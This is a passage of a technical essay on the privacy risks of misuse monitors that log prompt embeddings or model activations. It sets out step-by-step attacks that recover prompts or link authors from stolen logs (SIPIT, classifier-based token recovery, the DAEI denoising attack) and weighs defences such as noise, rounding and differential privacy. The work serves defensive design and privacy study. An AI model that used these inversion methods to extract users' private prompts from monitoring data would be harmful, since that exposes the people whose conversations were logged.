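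Embeddings seem to link a person's texts mostly by topic, but encoders built to capture writing style can link them more reliably. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared encoders on finding other texts by the same author, with a score of 100 if a correct text always came first. The style encoder LUAR-CRUD scored 77.6, while the general-purpose Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 35.2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder in Clio, scored 49.0. Designers should therefore avoid style encoders unless the monitor needs them, since someone who steals the embeddings can't apply a style encoder later without first recovering the text.

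*PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) also found that ordinary embeddings lose some of an author's habits. The researchers took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users and trained classifiers to identify the author of a new prompt. A classifier using embeddings was right 52.4% of the time, compared with 63.0% for one using word counts and about 0.1% for chance. But their filters did not remove near-duplicate prompts, which probably raised accuracy. The embeddings were also almost useless for deciding whether a prompt came from any known user. At the threshold where false positives and false negatives were equally common, each occurred 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

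Rewriting prompts before they reach the provider offers limited protection. Full paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Patel and colleagues' best classifier from 64.2% to 42.9%, which they describe as a catastrophic failure but is still hundreds of times better than chance. Pham and colleagues found that two rewriting tools, one of which replaced names with placeholders, made a negligible difference. They count a user as identified if any one of that user's conversations is linked to them, so a tool has to disguise every conversation.

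The attacker can also group conversations by author without knowing who anyone is. Pham and colleagues scored these groups on what share of the conversations grouped with a given one have the same author, and what share of that author's conversations the group contains. The combined score was 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines. An attacker might learn from such a group that the person asking about chemotherapy also asked about a particular employer and a small town. Together, these details could identify the person even though no single prompt does.

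Stolen text would be more useful than stolen embeddings for identifying people. When Lermen and colleagues had language models read the 100 closest profiles and choose among them, the share of people found at 99% precision rose from 4.4% to 45.1%. An attacker with only embeddings would first have to reconstruct the profiles, which would introduce errors.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor for attacks divided among many accounts. It clusters related activity and, once a cluster is large enough, has a language model judge the conversations together. The monitor needs to link ten accounts working on parts of one intrusion, and the same ability would let a thief link one patient's ten conversations about her treatment.

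Song and Raghunathan trained encoders to hide authorship, which reduced the success of their attack by about 80% with little loss on four text-classification benchmarks. But none of those benchmarks involved linking texts by author, and hiding style would still leave similarities in topic. Anything that makes related prompts harder for an attacker to group, including added noise, also makes them harder for the monitor to group.

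The provider can give its own analysts an advantage only by other means, such as restricting who can search the embeddings or deleting them sooner. It could also store embeddings only for prompts that a first classifier finds suspicious. This would probably exclude Priya Nair's request, but also the harmless-looking parts of an attack split across several prompts.

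## Recovering prompts from a language model's internal activations

A provider can also monitor prompts without a separate encoder, because the language model that answers a prompt already computes an activation for every token at each layer. A small classifier called a probe can turn these activations into a misuse score. But logged activations contain far more detail about the prompt than a single embedding does, and an attacker can often reconstruct the prompt from them almost word for word.

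### How a probe turns activations into a score

The simplest probe applies the attribute-inference classifier's formula to a token's activation at one layer instead of to the embedding, and gives each token a score between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (2, −1, 3), the weights are (1, 0.5, 1) and the constant is −2. The sum is 2 − 0.5 + 3 − 2 = 2.5, which gives a score of 0.92. The activation (3, 1, 1) gives the same score, so nobody can recover the activation from the score.

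*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a more elaborate probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The probe compresses each activation and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so a token's score also reflects earlier messages. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. A second language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The probe slowed Beam's output by only 0.6% but needed an extra GPU.

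According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a research tool for finding out what information a model's activations contain. A thief could use them the same way on a stolen log of activations.

The table shows what a provider might log for a 1,000-token prompt. It assumes a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and two bytes per number. The prompt itself would take up about 4 kilobytes.

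| What the provider logs | Size | What a thief could probably recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every token's activation at one layer | 8 megabytes | Nearly the whole prompt |
| One vector, such as the average over all tokens | 8 kilobytes | The topic, and much of the wording if the prompt is very short |
| The highest score, to two decimal places | 1 byte | How suspicious the prompt looked |

### Identifying each token from its activation

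*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) describes an attack on systems in which several people's computers each run some of a model's layers. Each computer receives activations from the one before it, so a participant can collect the activations of other people's prompts. Someone who steals a monitor's activation log has much the same data.

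An activation depends on all the tokens up to that point, but Luo and colleagues found that the latest token matters most. They compared two sentences about an animal sitting on the floor, identical except that one said "dog" and the other "cat". After the first layer, the activations differed greatly at that word and only slightly at the words after it. Activations for the same token therefore form clusters, and an attacker can train a classifier to identify the token from its activation. Long prompts are no harder to recover than short ones, and a mistake on one token hardly affects the next.

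Researchers tested three attackers. The first can send unlimited prompts through the model and has training text similar to the victims' prompts. The second has text unlike the victims' prompts and covers the tokens missing from it by placing them after random sequences. The third has no text and can make only a few queries, so it sends every token in the vocabulary through the model in random order, in some cases only once each. It then labels the stolen activations it is most confident about, trains a classifier on them, and uses a language model to fill the gaps.

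Luo and colleagues report accuracies above 90% for the first two attackers and typically above 50% for the third, but the results depend heavily on the layer. The table shows the percentage of tokens recovered from prompts with personal details for the second attacker and from Wikipedia text for the third.

| Attacker | Model | After the first layer | About halfway | After the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
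| Second | Phi-3.5 | 97 | 84 | 81 |
| Second | Llama 3.2 | 92 | 89 | 81 |
| Third, each token sent once | Phi-3.5 | 92 | 40 | 14 |
| Third, each token sent once | Llama 3.2 | 87 | 51 | 13 |
| Third, each token sent 16 times | Phi-3.5 | 100 | 60 | 31 |
| Third, each token sent 16 times | Llama 3.2 | 95 | 70 | 33 |

The third attacker is the most relevant to a provider that keeps its model private. Sending Phi-3.5's whole vocabulary of 32,064 tokens once would cost less than ten cents at the commercial prices Luo and colleagues quote. A customer could submit that many tokens in a few long prompts, then steal the log and train the attack on the activations. Logging only late layers would help against this attacker but much less against the second. In one example, the second attack recovered the full name "Olena Henricksen" from Llama 3.2's last layer, while vec2text did not. Luo and colleagues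 tested only open models with at most 36 layers, so accuracy on large commercial models is unknown.

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) considers an outside safety auditor who receives activations to check for misuse and secretly keeps them. If the auditor has the model's weights, they can search for input vectors that would produce the same activations, then replace each vector with the nearest token. This attack recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a token F1 of 86.9. Vec2text did far worse on embeddings of texts only 128 tokens long.

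Dong and colleagues trained a T5 model on about 9,500 general prompts to translate a language model's activations into text without using that model's weights. The T5 model reached a token F1 of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens, but it could not meaningfully reconstruct coding prompts. The researchers attribute this failure to the lack of similar prompts in the training data. An attacker could fix that by adding code.

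### Why different prompts have different activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model almost never discards part of the prompt, so the mistakes these attacks make don't show that information was lost. "Injective" means that two different inputs never give the same output. The theorem covers the standard design for language models that write from left to right, and it holds even for the activation of the last token alone.

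The proof starts with two different prompts, *s* and *s′*, and treats the distance between their last activations as a function of the model's weights θ:

$$g(\theta) = \lVert \mathbf{r}(s;\theta) - \mathbf{r}(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The prompts collide, meaning they have the same last activation, only if *g* is zero. The model combines real-analytic (very smooth) functions, so *g* is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume, as a curve drawn on a page has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by describing weights that give the two prompts different last activations. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. They also show that a step of ordinary training cannot map a region with volume into such a set, so training doesn't create collisions either.

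In a test of 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, no two prompts produced the same internal activations in any of the models tested. Someone could still deliberately build a model in which different prompts produce the same activations, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

A proof that activations differ doesn't by itself give an attacker a way to recover the prompt. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, and instead calls a model invertible if someone can find a working inversion method. Nikolaou and colleagues provide one, called SIPIT. It relies on the fact that a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it:

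1. The attacker runs candidate tokens through the model up to the logged layer until one gives the first logged activation. For Priya Nair's prompt, this is "I".
2. The attacker keeps "I", tries candidates for the second token, and stops at "am", which gives the second logged activation.
3. The attacker repeats this for each remaining token.

For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, SIPIT needs at most about a million attempts, even though more than 10⁹⁰ prompts of that length are possible. It usually needs far fewer, because it uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 perfectly, in an average of 28 seconds each. On a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 50 ten-token prompts perfectly after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, but each prompt took about nine minutes. At that speed, a 1,000-token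 prompt would take at least 15 hours, so a thief with a large log would probably prefer Luo and colleagues' classifier.

SIPIT requires the model's weights, the activations for every token, and knowledge of which layer the activations came from. An outsider who steals only the activation log of a private model cannot use SIPIT, but an employee or an intruder with wider access might be able to.

An attacker can also tell whether the recovery worked by running the recovered text back through the model. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) did this with GPT-2 and found that the error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong reconstructions than for correct ones. Their slower method recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly in its most thorough setting. Most mistakes involved common words such as articles and prepositions, and the method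 recovered nearly all words that carry meaning.

Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise", which is a fair description of a log that holds one for every token.

### What averaging, rounding and noise change

SIPIT recovers a prompt one token at a time, which doesn't work when the activations have been averaged across tokens. The average depends on every token at once, so an attacker cannot confirm the first token before moving on to the second. They would have to guess the whole prompt or train a model to reconstruct it, as with an embedding. The theorem behind SIPIT doesn't cover averages, though different prompts would probably still have different averages.

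No study discussed here attacks averaged activations, but *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) attacks another single vector, the last token's activation. It trains a small network to convert that activation into input for a second language model, which then writes out the text. This recovered roughly half the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages. For Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap with the original text (ROUGE-1, out of 100) fell from about 60 for eight-token passages to 36 for 64-token ones. A smaller Llama model scored 30 at both 128 and 256 tokens, though much of that overlap is probably common words. The reconstructions still largely kept the topic.

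The attack transferred partly to short clinical summaries, with a ROUGE-1 of 37 for activations from Mistral 7B. Its reconstructions also contained invented details, including an implausible body mass index. Vec2text scored 14 on the same summaries, and its correction loop, which is very effective on embeddings, did not improve its results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the last activation gives the loop less useful feedback. An average of all the tokens' activations might leak more or less than the last activation, since it draws on every token directly but mixes them together.

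Rounding or adding noise to the logged activation makes the attacker's task harder, because it no longer exactly matches the activation the correct token would produce. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still works if the error is less than half the smallest distance between two candidate tokens' activations. Across their sample of prompts, the smallest distance for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Rounding 4,096 numbers to two decimal places would typically cause a total error of about 0.18. If those distances are a good guide, SIPIT's guarantee would still hold at the last layer but not at the first.

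The log is still unsafe without the guarantee. Most candidates are much further apart than the closest pair, so an attacker who picks the one nearest to the logged activations will often be right. Nikolaou and colleagues' tests on compressed models don't establish how well this works, because they rounded the model's weights rather than the logged activations.

Dong and colleagues found that the attack using the model's weights failed even with the least noise they tried, but their T5 attack kept working until the noise badly damaged the model's answers. Luo and colleagues found a defence that cut the accuracy of their first attack on GPT-2 from at least 94% to at most 7%, but it reduced the model's output to nonsense. In both studies, the model had to finish its answer using the noisy activations. A monitor can add noise to a logged copy without affecting the answer. The relevant drawback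 is then the probe's loss of accuracy, which neither study measured.

### Prompts recovered from next-token probabilities

Engineers who debug a model may log its output probabilities as well as its activations. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before choosing one. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained a T5 model to reconstruct a prompt from the 32,000 probabilities that Llama 2 7B computes for the first token of its response. On prompts of up to 64 tokens, the T5 model recovered 27% exactly and had a token F1 of 78.

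Much of the information about the prompt is in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. The attack needed almost the whole list of probabilities to work well, so logging only the few most likely tokens would weaken it considerably. It was also poor at recovering names, for example turning the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship into the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program".

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) combined the probabilities from several steps of the response and found that they leak considerably more about the prompt than earlier work had shown. A log of responses alone also reveals a lot about the prompts. A model that Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained to guess prompts from the chat version's written responses recovered none exactly but reached a token F1 of 65.

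### Scoring the prompt and discarding the activations

The safest choice is to compute the score while the prompt is still in memory and then delete the activations. If the provider keeps only the highest score, rounded to two decimal places, the record has just 101 possible values and cannot contain Priya Nair's name or illness. The record could still wrongly mark her as a suspect if the provider stores it next to her account number.

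Storing a full-precision score for every token would be riskier. A thief with the model and the probe could try SIPIT's search on the scores, looking for the token that produces each one. A 32-bit score has billions of possible values, while a vocabulary has only about 100,000 tokens, so many of the scores might each match only one token. This attack appears to be untested.

Deleting the activations also requires finding every copy. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that can run a probe either before the model produces its next token or in the background. The background option doesn't delay the response, but it holds activations in a queue, and a crash report might copy them. OpenAI's temporary store of key/value tensors poses a similar risk, and Nikolaou and colleagues describe a leak of such data as a natural opportunity to use SIPIT.

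The main drawback is that the provider can't rescore old traffic with a better probe, whether to look for earlier attempts at a newly discovered attack or to re-examine a disputed score. Running several probes at once would help a little, but only with kinds of misuse the provider already knows to look for.

Keeping activations is a poor way to avoid these losses. A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so old activations lose most of their value when the provider replaces the model. Developers don't need them to train new probes either. Alfano and colleagues produced their training activations by running saved conversations through Beam. A provider that needs to re-score some conversations could keep the text instead, which takes up far less space and which staff are more likely to treat as private.

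## Adding noise to stored embeddings

A provider that wants to keep embeddings rather than scores can add a small random amount to every number before saving them. Exact reconstruction depends on fine detail in the embedding, but most monitoring doesn't, so the right amount of noise might prevent inversion while leaving the monitor working. In early tests, a certain amount of noise seemed to do both, but the attacks used in those tests hadn't been adapted to noise.

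### What noise does to an embedding of length 1

The usual choice is Gaussian noise, which adds to each number in the embedding a random amount drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation, σ, sets the typical size of these amounts. Elaasar and Lopes scaled all their embeddings to length 1, a common practice. In a length-1 embedding of 1,536 numbers, the typical size of an entry is about 0.026, so even noise with σ = 0.01 is large by comparison.

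The total length of the noise is about σ√*d*, where *d* is the number of entries. For σ = 0.01 and *d* = 1,536, that is 0.01 × 39.2 = 0.39. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the embedding, so Pythagoras gives the cosine similarity between the noisy embedding and the original:

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2 d}}$$

| σ | Length of the noise | Similarity to the original | Typical shift in a probe's score |
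| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 3.92 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The last column shows why monitoring can still work. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, so if the weights have length 1, the noise shifts the score by a Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. The noise vector has length 0.39, but it is spread over 1,536 directions, and only the direction of the probe's weights affects the score.

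Suppose a typical harmless prompt scores 0.50, a typical attack scores 0.60 and the monitor flags anything above 0.55. At σ = 0.01, noise would move one of these prompts across the threshold less than once in a million times. At σ = 0.1, it would do so 31% of the time. Prompts that score closer to the threshold would cross it more often. The same arithmetic applies to matching prompts against a library of known attacks.

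The same applies to an attacker who knows everything in a prompt except the name and is testing guesses. In the invented sick-note example, the versions with "Nair" and "Nayar" had a similarity of 0.987, which puts their embeddings 0.16 apart. The right name's similarity score is higher by 0.013 on average, and at σ = 0.01 the noise changes that gap by about 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016, so the attacker will almost always pick the right name. Even at σ = 0.1, which would ruin the monitor in the example above, the attacker would be right 79% of the time.

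### Attacks trained on clean embeddings

Morris and colleagues added noise to GTR-base embeddings and attacked them with ten rounds of vec2text. They also measured how well a search engine still worked, using NDCG@10, which scores the ranking of the first ten results from 0 to 1. The table gives their averages over a collection of search tasks.

| σ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
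| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At σ = 0.01, search lost 2% of its quality and vec2text lost 87% of its BLEU score. The loss in search quality varied by task, from under 1% for finding similar Quora questions to about 6% for one collection of news articles. (The main text of the paper gives σ = 0.1 as the level at which search is unharmed and BLEU falls by 10%. The full results show that this happened at 0.001, so a provider that followed the main text would wreck its own search.)

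Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five of the collections, with 1,000 queries and 1,000 documents from each, and also found that 0.01 worked best.

Both teams used attack models trained only on clean embeddings. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker might do better by training with noise. They also warn that even when the BLEU score is low, an attacker could still work out something coarser, such as a patient's treatment.

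### Attacks trained to expect noise

An attacker can adapt by training vec2text on noisy embeddings, but this helps only a little. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that it raised BLEU from 13 to 19 on GTR-base at σ = 0.01, and attributes the limited gain to the correction loop. In the paper's scenario, the encoder service adds noise to everything it returns, so the attacker compares a noisy target with a noisy embedding of the guess. For a 768-number embedding, the combined noise has a length of 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the noise in one embedding. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks until mostly noise is left, and the corrector starts to fix mistakes that aren't there.

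Their own attack, DAEI, removes some of the noise first:

1. The attacker trains a small network, the denoiser, to compute a correction *r*(**y**) for each noisy embedding **y**.
2. They train an inverter to turn the corrected embeddings into text.
3. They train the denoiser and the inverter together, so that the denoiser preserves the details the inverter needs.
4. They train a corrector, and denoise both the target and the embedding of each guess before comparing them.

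A denoiser would normally learn from pairs of noisy and clean embeddings, but here the attacker has no clean ones. Wang and colleagues get around this with a formula from statistics called Stein's unbiased risk estimate. The denoiser minimises

$$\lVert r(\mathbf{y}) \rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,r(\mathbf{y})$$

The first term penalises large corrections. The second favours corrections that pull nearby points together, because the divergence, div *r*, is then negative. On average, minimising this sum has the same effect as minimising the squared distance to the clean embeddings. The attacker needs to know only σ, and can estimate it to within about 1% by sending the same text to the service ten times and measuring how much the returned embeddings vary.

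Wang and colleagues trained on up to seven million texts and tested on texts cut to 32 tokens. The table shows BLEU and token F1 at σ = 0.01, both out of 100.

| Attack | GTR-base, BLEU | GTR-base, F1 | GTE-base, BLEU | GTE-base, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vec2text, no noise to overcome | 62.5 | 86.6 | 43.9 | 76.2 |
| Vec2text trained on clean embeddings | 13.5 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 32.2 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy embeddings | 19.2 | 58.1 | 12.5 | 39.6 |
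| DAEI | 48.8 | 77.2 | 31.5 | 63.4 |

DAEI recovers most of the wording that the noise seemed to hide, even though its denoiser removed only 29% of the squared error from GTR-base embeddings and 24% from GTE-base embeddings before joint training. Much of the wording evidently survives noise of this size, but older attacks couldn't use it.

The most relevant test for a misuse monitor used toxic prompts from Anthropic that were not in the training data. DAEI's F1 on them was 88.8, compared with 89.1 for vec2text without noise. On medical exam questions, its BLEU was 49, compared with 67 without noise. Wang and colleagues don't report how many names or complete texts they recovered.

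A provider gains little protection by varying σ from record to record so that the attacker can't train for one level. DAEI trained at σ = 0.01 still had a BLEU of 49 when σ was 0.005 and 40 when it was 0.02.

Attacking a monitor's log may be easier than Wang and colleagues assume. If the encoder is public, the attacker can embed any text without noise, add the noise themselves, and train a denoiser on the pairs of noisy and clean embeddings. They can also embed their guesses at the logged text without noise. Nobody seems to have published a test of this attack, but it should work at least as well as DAEI.

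Values of σ are not directly comparable between encoders, so a designer should compare the similarity between clean and noisy embeddings instead. At σ = 0.01, Wang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.966 for GTE-base, close to the 0.964 that the formula gives for 768 numbers. For GTR-base they measured 0.918, which would fit embeddings of length 0.64 rather than 1. The shorter length may come from a mistake in the original vec2text code, which skips GTR-base's final layer, as Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*. If so, σ = 0.01 was stronger noise in Morris and colleagues' test than it would be for embeddings of length 1. For a 1,536-number embedding, the same σ gives a similarity of 0.93. This lies between the similarities for the two encoders that DAEI attacked successfully, so σ = 0.01 is probably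 too weak there as well.

*TextCrafter* (2025) proposes learned noise instead. The defender trains a classifier to recognise personal information and a private network to add noise to each embedding. The paper assumes that the attacker has neither model. This assumption is risky for a monitor because its staff would have access to both models, and an intruder might too. An attacker with texts and their matching protected embeddings could also train on those pairs without either model.

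### How much stronger noise costs

Chen and colleagues tested ALGEN, their attack that needs up to 1,000 leaked pairs, against noise up to σ = 1. They also trained two classifiers on the noisy embeddings to measure how useful the embeddings remained. One classified film reviews as positive or negative. The other classified pairs of sentences by whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The table shows results for text-embedding-ada-002, whose embeddings each contain 1,536 numbers.

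| σ | Reviews: attack's ROUGE-L | Reviews: accuracy (%) | Sentence pairs: attack's ROUGE-L | Sentence pairs: accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.2 | 92 | 38.2 | 74.5 |
| 0.01 | 17.6 | 90 | 35.6 | 67 |
| 0.05 | 9.4 | 82.5 | 20.6 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 71 | 18.7 | 44 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 53.5 | 11.9 | 30.5 |
| Random embeddings | 6.6 | 56.5 | 12.4 | 40.5 |

Noise of 0.01 severely degrades ordinary vec2text but barely affects ALGEN. ALGEN has no correction loop for the noise to disrupt, and it mostly recovers only approximate wording even without noise.

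At σ = 0.05, the review classifier still gets 82.5% right, while the attack scores not far above its result for random embeddings. Accuracy on the harder task falls most of the way to chance. Misuse detection includes both fairly easy tasks, such as recognizing that a prompt concerns ransomware, and harder ones, such as telling a criminal from someone defending a hospital's network. A monitor that only sorts prompts by broad topic might therefore still work at σ = 0.05.

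Each accuracy figure comes from 200 test examples, so it could be off by four to seven points. ALGEN is also a weaker attack than DAEI, which Wang and colleagues tested only with noise up to σ = 0.02. A provider that relied on σ = 0.05 would be assuming that stronger attacks can't overcome that much noise.

### Differential privacy for a single record

Differential privacy removes that bet, because it limits what any attack can learn, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let *M*(*x*) be the noisy record that the provider stores for prompt *x*. The method is differentially private if, for every two prompts *x* and *x′* and every set *O* of possible records,

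$$\Pr[M(x) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in O] + \delta$$

Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, with smaller values making it stronger, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. When ε is 1, *e*^ε is about 2.7. Ignoring δ, Priya Nair's prompt is then at most 2.7 times as likely to produce any given record as a request for a pancake recipe is. An attacker who thought there was a 1% chance that she had asked about chemotherapy could raise that estimate to at most 2.7% by studying the record.

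The Gaussian mechanism achieves this by adding noise with

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Δ is the largest possible distance between two embeddings, which is 2 when all embeddings have length 1. The standard proof covers ε below 1. With ε just under 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation σ of the noise added to each number is about 9.7. The noise added to an embedding of 1,536 numbers then has a length of about 380, compared with 1 for the embedding itself.

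Adding this much noise makes a single record useless to both the attacker and the monitor. The record's similarity to the original embedding is about 0.003, while the similarity between two unrelated embeddings is typically 0.026 above or below zero by chance. The attacker choosing between Nair and Nayar would be right 50.3% of the time, and the monitor couldn't recognise an attack.

Averages over many records can still be informative, because independent noise cancels out. The noise in an average of *N* records has a length of 380/√*N*, which is 0.38 for a million records and 0.12 for ten million. A provider could compare its average prompt embedding in March with April's, but it couldn't find a new kind of abuse by clustering, because it couldn't tell which records belong together. Even if it knew of a suspicious group of 1,000 accounts with one record each, the noise in the group's average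 would have a length of 12.

The provider gets a much more accurate average by computing it from clean embeddings and adding noise once, at the end. One record can move an average of *N* embeddings by at most 2/*N*, so noise of length 380/*N* is enough. An average of a thousand prompts is then as accurate as an average of a million separately noised ones. This method is called central differential privacy, while the local kind protects each record. It suits a provider that wants to publish the average embedding of a large group. It does not protect the log itself, because the provider has to hold the clean embeddings until it has computed the average.

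### Metric differential privacy

Ordinary differential privacy has to hide the difference between any two prompts, however dissimilar, which is why it takes so much noise. Metric differential privacy relaxes this by making the promise depend on the distance *d*(*x*, *x′*) between the prompts:

$$\Pr[M(x) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x, x')}\,\Pr[M(x') \in O]$$

With ε = 12, the embeddings of the sick-note request with "Nair" and with "Nayar" are 0.16 apart, so a record can be at most about 7 times as likely under one version as under the other. Swapping chemotherapy for dialysis gives an assumed similarity of 0.941 and a distance of 0.34, which raises the limit to about 60. For an unrelated prompt whose embedding is at right angles to the original, the limit is about 23 million.

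The guarantee therefore protects small details but barely protects the subject. A log with account numbers needs the opposite, because the subject is what the thief doesn't know. The guarantee also depends on the encoder. It protects a test result well if the encoder places "my HIV test was positive" close to "my HIV test was negative", and less well if it places them far apart. Embeddings of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, so an ε of 12 here guarantees only an ordinary ε of 24.

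Embeddings with many entries create another problem, because a standard way to achieve metric privacy is to add noise in a random direction with an average length of *d*/ε, where *d* is again the number of entries. For 1,536 entries and ε = 12, the noise would be 128 times as long as the embedding. To reduce it to 0.39, a provider would need an ε of about 3,900. The limit for Nair and Nayar would then be *e* to the power of 630, which is too high to offer any practical protection.

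Chen and colleagues tested two metric mechanisms with ε from 1 to 12. On the sentence pairs, the ALGEN attack scored between 10.9 and 13.4, close to the 12.4 that random embeddings score, so it had apparently learned nothing from the records. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither mechanism is effective because ALGEN kept more than a quarter of its original score, but the attack gets that much by writing ordinary English.

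The accuracy results are harder to believe. On film reviews, the classifier scored 94.5% at ε = 12, slightly higher than without noise. With noise of length 128, the best possible classifier would be right only about 62% of the time, even if every positive review had the same embedding and every negative one had its exact opposite. The accuracy test may have used less noise than the inversion test, or the mechanism may differ from the standard one. Until this is resolved, designers shouldn't treat these figures as evidence that metric privacy protects a prompt without reducing accuracy.

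### Averaging repeated copies of a prompt

All these calculations assume the thief gets one noisy record per prompt. If the monitor logs the same prompt *n* times with fresh noise, the thief can average the copies and cut the noise by a factor of √*n*. The table shows how similar the average is to the clean 1,536-number embedding.

| Copies | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 9.7 (ε near 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
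| 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.93 |

Averaging 100 copies with noise of σ = 0.01 leaves noise of 0.001 in each number. In Morris and colleagues' test, Vec2text lost a tenth of its BLEU score at that noise level, so the thief doesn't need a denoiser.

Repeated prompts are common. An automated agent may send the same instructions thousands of times a day, and a program that gets no answer usually tries again. A provider can also create multiple noisy copies of the same embedding by storing the clean version and adding new noise each time it exports it. Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker can average only the embeddings of texts they submit themselves, but an attacker who has a log with duplicates can average those too.

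The thief has to work out which records are noisy copies of the same embedding. Account numbers and times make this easy. Without them, two copies at σ = 0.01 still stand out because their similarity is 0.87. At σ = 0.1 their similarity is only 0.06, and a thief would struggle to find the copies in a large log.

Differential privacy accounts for repeated records by adding up their epsilons. A hundred records of one prompt, each with an ε of 1, together guarantee only an ε of 100. The same sum applies to a person's different prompts, so the ε of one record is a poor measure of the protection for someone who has asked about her treatment every day for months.

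A provider can stop the simplest version of the attack by computing the noise from the prompt's text and a secret key. Identical prompts then get identical noise, so averaging their embeddings doesn't remove it. But anyone who steals the key can test guesses about a prompt as accurately as if there were no noise. Reworded prompts also get different noise but have similar embeddings, so averaging them would still reveal what the prompts have in common, such as the illness of someone who keeps rephrasing a question about chemotherapy.

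## Shortening, rounding and transforming embeddings

Instead of adding noise to every number in an embedding, a provider can store fewer numbers, store each number less precisely, or transform the embeddings so that an attack model trained on unmodified embeddings fails. Shortening and rounding also save storage, so a monitor might use them anyway. However, in several of the most encouraging tests of these methods, the attacker did not know how the provider had changed the embeddings.

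### How much room a prompt needs

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000³² different texts of 32 tokens. To give each of them its own value, a record needs

$$32 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 479 \text{ bits}$$

The table compares this with what a provider might keep of an embedding from text-embedding-3-small.

| What the provider stores | Bits | Multiple of 479 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,536 numbers at 32 bits each | 49,152 | 103 |
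| 1,536 numbers at 8 bits each | 12,288 | 26 |
| 256 numbers at 32 bits each | 8,192 | 17 |
| 1,536 numbers at 1 bit each | 1,536 | 3.2 |
| 256 numbers at 1 bit each | 256 | 0.5 |

Only the last record has too few bits to distinguish every possible text, and even it may have enough to distinguish the texts people write. Most token sequences are gibberish, and English is predictable enough that common estimates put it at around one bit per character. A 32-token prompt might then need only about 130 bits. A thief who wants a single fact needs even fewer, since ten bits can pick out one illness from a thousand and 33 bits can pick out one person from everyone alive. Compression therefore doesn't rule out recovery until it is severe enough that the monitor also loses most of its information.

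The counting argument can only rule out recovery, because having enough bits to identify a text doesn't guarantee that anyone can reconstruct it. A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, enough to give practically every sentence ever written its own value, but the only way to recover a sentence from its hash is by guessing. An encoder may also use some of the embedding's bits for something other than the wording. Ondov and colleagues reconstructed clinical trial summaries that averaged 304 tokens, which need at most about 4,500 bits. The embeddings had about seven times that many bits, but the researchers demonstrated recovery of the substance, not the exact text.

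### Storing fewer numbers

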